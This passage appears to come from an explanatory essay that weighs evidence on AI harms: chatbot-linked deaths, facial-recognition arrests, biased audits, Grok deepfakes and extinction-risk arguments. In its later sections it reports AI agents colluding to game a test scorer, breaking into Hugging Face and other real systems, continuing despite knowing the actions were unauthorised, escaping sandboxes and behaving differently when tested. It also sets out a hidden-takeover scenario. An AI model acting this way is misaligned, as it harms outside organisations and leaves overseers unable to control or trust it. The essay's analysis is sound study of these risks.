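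One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who liked painting and photography. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone with his character would suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts this, it will rule out some of the usual explanations. But this account comes from the family's lawyers, and some people hide their distress from everyone around them.

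Other lawsuits involve different kinds of harm:

- The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, says that ChatGPT encouraged her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate is suing both OpenAI and Microsoft. The son's estate has brought its own suit against OpenAI, and in April 2026 a judge let it proceed, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.
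- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes their claim that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence.
- Thirty people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in September 2026. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the families of seven other victims had already sued because the company didn't alert police to the alleged shooter. Their case depends largely on whether a warning would have prevented the attack.

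The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much harm chatbots do, because it also depends on publicity and on how many lawyers take an interest. For example, eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share large identical passages because the states coordinated and used the same lawyers. The eight complaints are therefore closer to a single accusation than to eight independent ones.

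Lawsuits also overrepresent the worst outcomes, since people rarely sue over a conversation that did no damage. Their great advantage as evidence is that a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which outside researchers almost never see.

### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot.

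These percentages look tiny, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society. The number of people is the number of users multiplied by the share:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

Adding these together would count some people twice. The totals are also less exact than they look. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a good detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users were planning suicide, and a detector caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 799,000 by mistake, and miss 80,000.

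Even perfect detection wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people were suicidal before chatbots existed, and some of them now talk to one about it. In 2023, the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that about 1.4 per cent of American adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. The share planning in a typical week would be about 0.03 per cent if each of them had planned for only one week, and 1.4 per cent if they had all planned throughout the year. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent lies between the two, so these figures can't show whether ChatGPT users are more or less suicidal than other people. The comparison is also imprecise because OpenAI's users live all over the world and some people never tell a chatbot how they feel.

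To find out whether ChatGPT causes distress, researchers would need a comparison group of similar people who don't use it. They could randomly give some people access and ask others to go without for several months, then compare how many in each group became suicidal. Random assignment matters because people who choose to confide in a chatbot may already be lonelier or more troubled than people who don't.

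Such a trial could measure distress, but measuring deaths would be difficult. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people would die by suicide in a year, close to the worldwide rate, and a chatbot raised this to 12. Researchers would need more than four million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only a very large company could do this, perhaps by giving a safer version of its chatbot to a random half of its users first. Someone would also have to link the company's records to death records, which raises serious privacy problems.

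OpenAI made a more limited comparison of its models, in which clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users got bad answers. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. But the improvement suggests that a safer chatbot than GPT-4o was possible, which may help the families who are suing.

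### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

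People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. This result has attracted the most concern. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so the result doesn't simply mean that lonely people used ChatGPT more. But they didn't randomly assign the amount of use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

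On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues caution that every group used a chatbot, so the changes might be due to holidays or the season.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use voice or text, so that comparison is better evidence of cause and effect. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences were tiny, about 0.03 or 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and the advantages faded with heavier use. People assigned to a voice also talked for longer, partly because of the voice, so adjusting for time removes some of the effect that the random assignment was meant to measure.

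This trial is weak evidence about the deaths in the lawsuits. Its participants were about 40 years old on average and used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial was also too small to detect rare, severe harms. If nobody in a group of 981 had a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would be more than two million people among 800 million users.

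### Delusions and treatment

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published one of the most detailed cases in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat records show that the chatbot encouraged this belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital but fell ill again about three months later.

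Her chat records are better evidence than a patient's memory, because doctors could see the chatbot agreeing with her false belief. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking a stimulant medicine, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had stopped her antipsychotic and gone back to the stimulant and the chatbot. We can't tell from a single case how much each of these factors contributed.

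A Danish team including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose use of chatbots might have made them worse, most often by strengthening delusions. That is about 1 in 1,400, but it is not a measure of risk. Doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher, but some of the 38 might have got worse anyway. The team also found patients who used chatbots in helpful ways, such as to learn about their illness.

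There is better evidence that a chatbot designed for treatment can help. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for therapy. They randomly assigned 106 adults to four weeks of access and 104 to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by about half on average among users with depression, much more than in the waiting group.

Unlike Fang and colleagues, the Dartmouth team had a comparison group without a chatbot, so their evidence of benefit is stronger than the loneliness trial's evidence of harm. But they built Therabot for treatment, and staff watched for signs of danger, so the trial doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot is safe for a teenager using it unsupervised. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial also can't show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist. A chatbot could help many people a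 little while severely harming a few, and a trial of 210 people would probably not detect such rare harm.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches. Face-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry picture from a shop's security camera. By Williams's account, a detective conceded during questioning that the computer seemed to have got it wrong, but police still kept him in custody. They held him for about 30 hours, and the case ended about two weeks later. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone.

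The police's second check was poor. They showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked Williams. Software that searches for similar faces will find people who look like the thief, so a witness may easily choose one of them. A witness who appears to confirm the match is often repeating the software's mistake.

Large databases make false face matches more likely. Suppose software wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons. If police search ten million photographs for a thief, they should expect about ten false matches, even though at most one person in the database is the thief. A face match can be a useful lead, but it is weak grounds for an arrest unless something else connects the person to the crime.

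In 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in North Dakota after facial recognition software matched her to a suspect. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans, most of them black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a match by facial recognition software. It examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence against them. The true number of wrongful arrests is certainly higher, because police often don't tell suspects that they used the software, and innocent people sometimes accept a plea deal. But nobody knows how many searches the police made or how often those searches led to the right person, so there is no reliable error rate.

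Research on bias helps to explain why so many of the known victims are black. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that judged whether a face was male or female. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested programs that match faces, a task closer to finding a suspect. With many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for some racial groups than for others. The best programs have improved since then, but police don't always use the best programs or clear photographs.

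### Bias in hiring and medicine

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can meet both standards of fairness. People therefore have to decide which standard matters more.

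A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that hospital software meant to pick out the sickest patients for extra help was instead predicting how much their care would cost. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated the black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

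More recent audits test language models by changing one detail and leaving everything else the same. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three models to rank real CVs for real job descriptions, after giving the CVs names that Americans associate with different groups. The models favoured the white-associated names in 85 per cent of tests and the female-associated names in only 11 per cent. But when An and colleagues (2025) asked several leading chatbots to score about 361,000 invented CVs, the chatbots favoured women. They also gave black men lower scores than white men with the same qualifications.

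Because the researchers chose the names at random, they can be confident that the names caused the differences in scores. The conflicting results for women suggest that the direction of bias depends on the model and the task, so one audit can't show how AI in general treats women. These audits also can't show how many people missed out on a job, because a recruiter may ignore the score. Some applicants are now trying to prove in court that hiring software unfairly rejected them. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers rejected him, is suing the software company Workday for discrimination, and in 2025 a judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim.

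In 2025 Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, changing only details such as the patient's race, income or sexuality. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They also recommended advanced scans more often for rich patients than for poor ones with the same symptoms. Doctors who followed this advice would treat patients unfairly, but the experiment didn't affect any real patient's care.

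### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the deepfakes publicly, where the women and their friends could see them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that showed children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period.

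The larger figure has little sampling error because it is based on about 13,000 images in the sample. The figure for children is based on only about a hundred, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The definition of "sexualized" included people in swimwear, and some of the images may have shown invented people or adults who had consented. The estimate is therefore not a count of victims, though the number of victims was clearly large.

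On 9 January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image-making on X to paying users, which critics called a way to charge for abuse. Days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot, xAI said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The episode shows how much a company's choices matter. People could already make such images with specialist apps, but X made the tool available to millions of users and published the results.

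The problem predates Grok. In 2024 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. In 2026 UNICEF and its partners estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been targets in the past year. Surveys can overcount if people misunderstand the question, but they also miss victims who don't know that such an image exists.

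### How strong is the evidence about causes?

The causal evidence is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Sharing a fake sexual image of a woman who never agreed to it violates her privacy and dignity, and establishing that doesn't require a controlled trial. Showing that it also causes depression or drives her out of a job would require more evidence.

Investigators could trace each step from the security camera footage to Williams's wrongful arrest and jailing. Without the facial recognition match, police would have had no reason to suspect him, but officers still chose to rely on it, so the software was only one cause. The audits of hiring and medical systems give excellent evidence of how the software behaves, but much less evidence of what happens to people.

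Evidence about chatbots and suicide is the weakest of the three. Suicide usually has several causes, so a chat record can show that a chatbot said something appalling without showing that the person would otherwise have lived. Some cases are easier to judge. If the woman with epilepsy reduced her medicine on a schedule that ChatGPT gave her, and the reduction killed her, the link between the chatbot's advice and her death is fairly direct.

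Courts can decide such cases without a large clinical trial. In an American civil case, a family generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. A jury could reasonably find that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death even if chatbots make no difference to the overall suicide rate. A clinical trial showing that chatbots help most people wouldn't clear OpenAI if ChatGPT had encouraged a particular person to die.

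The most certain harms are not the most serious ones. The uncertainty about deaths linked to chatbots is a reason to study them more carefully rather than ignore them. Weak evidence of harm would be reassuring only if researchers had done thorough studies capable of detecting it, and so far they haven't.

### Missing numbers

Nobody has a reliable total for any of these harms. The known wrongful arrests mostly involve people who found a lawyer or a journalist, and the known deaths linked to chatbots mostly involve families who had access to the messages. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software screened the application. The known cases therefore undercount these harms, and lawsuits and news reports make severe cases seem more typical than they are.

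Even a complete count of these harms would have to be compared with the harm people do without AI. Human recruiters also discriminate. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American companies and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively black names about 2 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. If software replaced those recruiters, it could make hiring fairer or less fair, and an audit of the software alone can't show which. Mistaken eyewitnesses also helped send innocent people to prison before police had face recognition.

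The benefits are just as hard to count. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Like the lawsuits, this survey has no comparison group, so it can't prove that Replika saved anyone. But people who take families' accounts of harm seriously should take the students' accounts seriously too. Sexual images made without the consent of the people they show have no comparable benefit.

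The companies have much of the missing information. OpenAI knows which version of ChatGPT each person used, how long they talked and how often its safeguards failed. Under strict privacy rules, it could let independent researchers compare users who received a safer version earlier with those who received it later. Without such access, researchers have to rely on small trials, and the public learns about the worst failures mainly through families' lawsuits.

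## Evidence that AI is becoming more capable and harder to control

The evidence that AI could cause human extinction is less direct than the evidence in a family's lawsuit over a death, which has already happened. It consists of signs that AI is gaining the abilities a takeover would require and signs that its developers can't reliably control it. Both kinds of evidence grew much stronger in 2026. They support different premises of Carlsmith's argument, which depends on all its premises, so even overwhelming evidence of AI's abilities can't make up for weak evidence about its aims.

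### Mathematical proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

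These results support Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science. The Riemann hypothesis may be the clearest case.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. That is an excellent result when a computer can help to sort good proofs from bad ones, but a system that tried to seize power and failed nine times out of ten would be noticed. We also cannot learn from a proof what a system would do if people tried to correct it.

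### Longer tasks

A takeover would require an AI to carry out coherent plans over weeks or months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress towards this with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes in half of its attempts.

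In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon to be at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That is four doublings in about a year. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, because the model had reached the limit of METR's tests.

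This supports the part of Carlsmith's first premise about making and carrying out plans. But a 50 per cent chance of success is a low standard for dangerous work. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it found that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks about five times shorter.

### AI that helps to build AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for something like the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and the team tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone has raised the pace to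 roughly 1.8 times what it was.

The estimate is very uncertain. Different analyses of the tests gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

Doubling the pace of AI research once leads to an explosion in ability only if the research does not get harder too quickly. Suppose researchers need 12 months to double a model's ability, and each doubling lets them work twice as fast. If each doubling requires the same amount of research, the next takes 6 months, the one after takes 3, and in theory the whole series fits into two years. But if each doubling requires two and a half times as much research as the one before, the next takes 15 months and the one after almost 19. Progress then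 slows down even though AI is helping more and more. METR's estimate concerns how much AI helps and provides much less evidence about how quickly the research gets harder. However, the team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

People are still essential to the process. In a separate test of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

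This evidence strengthens Carlsmith's second premise, about incentives, though his argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. A company that can work nearly twice as fast by giving more of its research to AI has a strong reason to do so, even if it is unsure how its systems will behave.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could break into software. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 of them were in contact, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, investigated the attack with two METR researchers. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026)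 reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledges that the models were misaligned. It blames four tendencies: cheating to earn a reward, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

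Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automatic scorer. Most people first assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but they had already found a way to work those out. They expected the scorer to reject answers that they had got by cheating. The scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

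Some agents wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorized, but the group carried on. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but no agent did. This is much better evidence about how agents behave than Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o, where the model gave good moral reasons for refusing to do harm. These agents could also recognize that an action was wrong, but recognizing it didn't stop them.

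The attack also tests the claim that people would notice a dangerous system in time. OpenAI missed at least two chances to stop the tests earlier. One of its teams had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand its importance, and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in. Once staff understood what had happened, they were able to stop the tests and quarantine the main model.

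### Halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote afterwards that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". According to Platformer, she thinks another jump of the same size in the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. The agents might then recruit newer models and influence how the company built the next ones, until they controlled the company. In late August she expected agents to be able to start such an operation within six months, a much weaker prediction than a takeover in that time.

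Her "50%" is an impression of severity rather than a probability, and there is no agreed scale for how close AI is to a takeover. She is comparing the attack with earlier cases of cheating, and it was a huge step beyond those. But the remaining steps may be harder, because the agents would have to stay in control after people started looking for them and eventually get chips and electricity without human workers.

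Cotra and her colleagues also couldn't examine the part of the episode that most resembles her scenario. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI states that the agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The public has only the company's brief account of that week.

Other people attribute the attack to bad security. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in July that the test was designed to get AI systems to hack, so a system that did was not "rogue". He blamed sloppiness at OpenAI and cited a *Financial Times* report that the company's staff had received warnings and were "unsurprised". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, agrees with Gebru that the main problem is the company's carelessness, and thinks basic engineering would have prevented the attack.

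The August reports contradict some of Newport's account. He described a single program following an odd plan to get the answers, but according to the reports, hundreds of agents cooperated across separate tests to fool a scorer. Newport was right about the most important point, that the agents were pursuing a test score. The published findings don't show any agent that meant to harm people or wanted power for its own sake.

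The takeover argument depends on a system pursuing a narrow aim at other people's expense, as these agents did, whether or not it hates people. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This is one of the clearest examples so far, outside a simple game, of what Bostrom called instrumental goals. Poor security made the attack on Hugging Face possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents carried it out.

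Khlaaf's argument is stronger about what people should do next. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack, developers can make a repeat much less likely without first solving the problem of machine motives. The investigators whom Axios interviewed doubt that better security will be enough as agents become more capable. Both could be true, since security measures that stop this year's agents may not stop next year's.

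The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988. A Cornell graduate student wrote the worm to measure the size of the early internet, but it accidentally disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network. The incident led to the first computer emergency response team, but a reliable international system took more than 15 years to build. The comparison supports the hope that institutions learn from accidents, but AI, unlike the worm, becomes more capable every few months while they are learning.

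### Other companies' disclosures

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, involving six of 141,006 test runs, in which its models broke into real organizations. Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had wrongly believed the models couldn't reach the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case that the first search missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

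*Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the two companies' incidents differed in seriousness. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, so they had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable description of most of the runs, but not all. The oldest of Anthropic's models recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. Another guessed correctly that it was on the real internet, but then decided it was not. The newest realized that its target was real and stopped.

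Meta soon reported that one of its models had behaved similarly, and Fortune notes that the cases at all three companies happened in internal tests rather than in products customers were using. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a library of code that many programmers use. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called their actions there "benign". The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies.

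A problem that appears at several companies probably isn't due only to carelessness at one of them. But the incidents aren't independent, because the companies train their models in similar ways and test them for the same skills. The tests also had safeguards switched off and rewarded breaking into systems, so they can't show how often an agent would break in while booking flights or writing reports.

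### Are newer models better behaved?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported fewer escapes from its test environments (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Its researchers put the model in a deliberately weakened environment to see whether it would use passwords or files from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic rates the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

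This is a large improvement in a few months, and it counts against the idea that more capable models must be harder to control. But a developer that put 1,200 agents into scenarios like these should still expect about 37 to go where they shouldn't, and the Hugging Face attack showed how one agent's discovery can spread to others.

Mythos 5.2 says more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version, in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. This raises Carlsmith's worry that a system may behave well only while it expects misbehaviour to be caught.

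A worst case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 per cent of Anthropic's scenarios and never misbehaved when it did. All of its misbehaviour would then come from the other 4 per cent, and to reach 3.1 per cent overall it would have to misbehave in about 78 per cent of them:

0.031 / 0.04 = 0.775

There is no evidence that the true figure is near that high. The 96 per cent comes from a different test, and a model can mention that it may be in a test without changing what it does. But the calculation shows why the 3.1 per cent alone isn't enough to answer the question. Researchers would also need to know whether the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

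In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In September Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the summer's incidents. In the document describing this change, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

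### A sceptical paper, one year later

Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at a business school in Tunis, argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that nothing in the real world supported the fear of extinction. He compared each step of the argument for extinction risk with the evidence and found that nobody had observed self-improving AI, machines with strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that people couldn't correct. He finished the paper on 30 November 2025, and a year later some of his claims look much weaker than others.

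Current models can prove famous theorems, write software and find security flaws, so it is no longer useful to call them "narrow", as he did. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which counts against his argument that AI was improving only because people kept spending more on computing power.

One of his arguments was weak even in 2025. He pointed out that spending on research had risen from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while annual gains on a well-known multiple-choice exam had fallen from 16.1 to 3.6 points. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum, however quickly the models are improving at other things.

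El Louadi also found it reassuring that chatbots flatter their users. He thought this showed too much deference to people, the opposite of the cold pursuit of useful goals that Bostrom predicted. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the same technology can produce both kinds of behaviour. An agent that has learned to please whoever grades it may flatter a human grader and try to fool an automatic one.

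El Louadi's central claim has held up better. No AI system has repeatedly improved itself without human direction, and METR doesn't think Mythos 5.2 could take over all of Anthropic's research. Nobody has observed lethal misalignment that developers couldn't correct. El Louadi was right to add that his finding "doesn't rule out future acceleration", since some acceleration seems to have followed within a year.

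His distinction between "observable" and "speculative" risks is less clear than he suggests. His table lists job losses as an observable risk and gives their current impact as more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but that figure is a forecast, like the prediction of extinction. The biggest change since 2025 is that companies have published detailed records of misalignment, so it now belongs partly in the observable column.

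### From an incident to extinction

The July 2026 attack proved that AI agents can cooperate without instructions, attack a company that had nothing to do with their task, and continue after recognizing that they probably shouldn't. Before then, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted all three. The attack also strongly supports Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use, because OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced developers in the world, didn't know what its agents were doing.

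The attack gives much less support to Carlsmith's later premises. The fourth requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, but Scientific American reports that the disclosed damage at Hugging Face was limited. The fifth requires irreversible human disempowerment, but OpenAI's staff ended this attack soon after they understood it.

The attack should raise someone's estimate of the risk of extinction only to the extent that it was more likely in a world heading for an AI takeover than in one that isn't. If it was twice as likely, a person who started with Carlsmith's original 5 per cent should move to about 9.5 per cent. If it was equally likely in both, the estimate shouldn't change. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff were unsurprised, which suggests that careless testing of persistent agents would probably lead to something like this in either world. The estimate should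 therefore rise only modestly, and the attack shouldn't be treated as a small-scale version of extinction.

Some kinds of evidence would better show how likely an AI takeover is. If agents kept gathering access when no reward depended on it, or hid from their developers for months, a takeover would look much more likely. It would look less likely if break-ins became rare as models grew more capable, including in situations where the models had no reason to suspect a test. Cotra's forecast covers the period up to the end of February 2027, but it is hard to check. If nobody has found a hidden operation inside an AI company by then, there may not be one, or the agents may have hidden it well.

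## How likely experts think extinction is, and why they disagree

Experts' typical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent. They vary partly because researchers have asked about different outcomes, from the death of every human being to a disaster costing $100 billion, and about periods from five years to the whole of the future. Experts also disagree, mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

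### The 5 per cent figure

The most quoted estimate is 5 per cent, which comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They offered payment, and 2,778 of them took part, about 15 per cent.

Each person answered one of three questions about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One question had no time limit, and another covered the next 100 years. The median answer to each was 5 per cent. The third was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10 per cent.

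This is logically backwards, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and the wording probably changed the answers. The same thing happened with dates. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but those asked about every occupation gave 2116.

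The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so "5 per cent chance of extinction" is a misreading. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says it is unclear how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence it is a small part.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two critics of the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions assume people will eventually build machines that can do every task. A separate question about whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity does assume this, but the three extinction questions do not, and they got similar answers.

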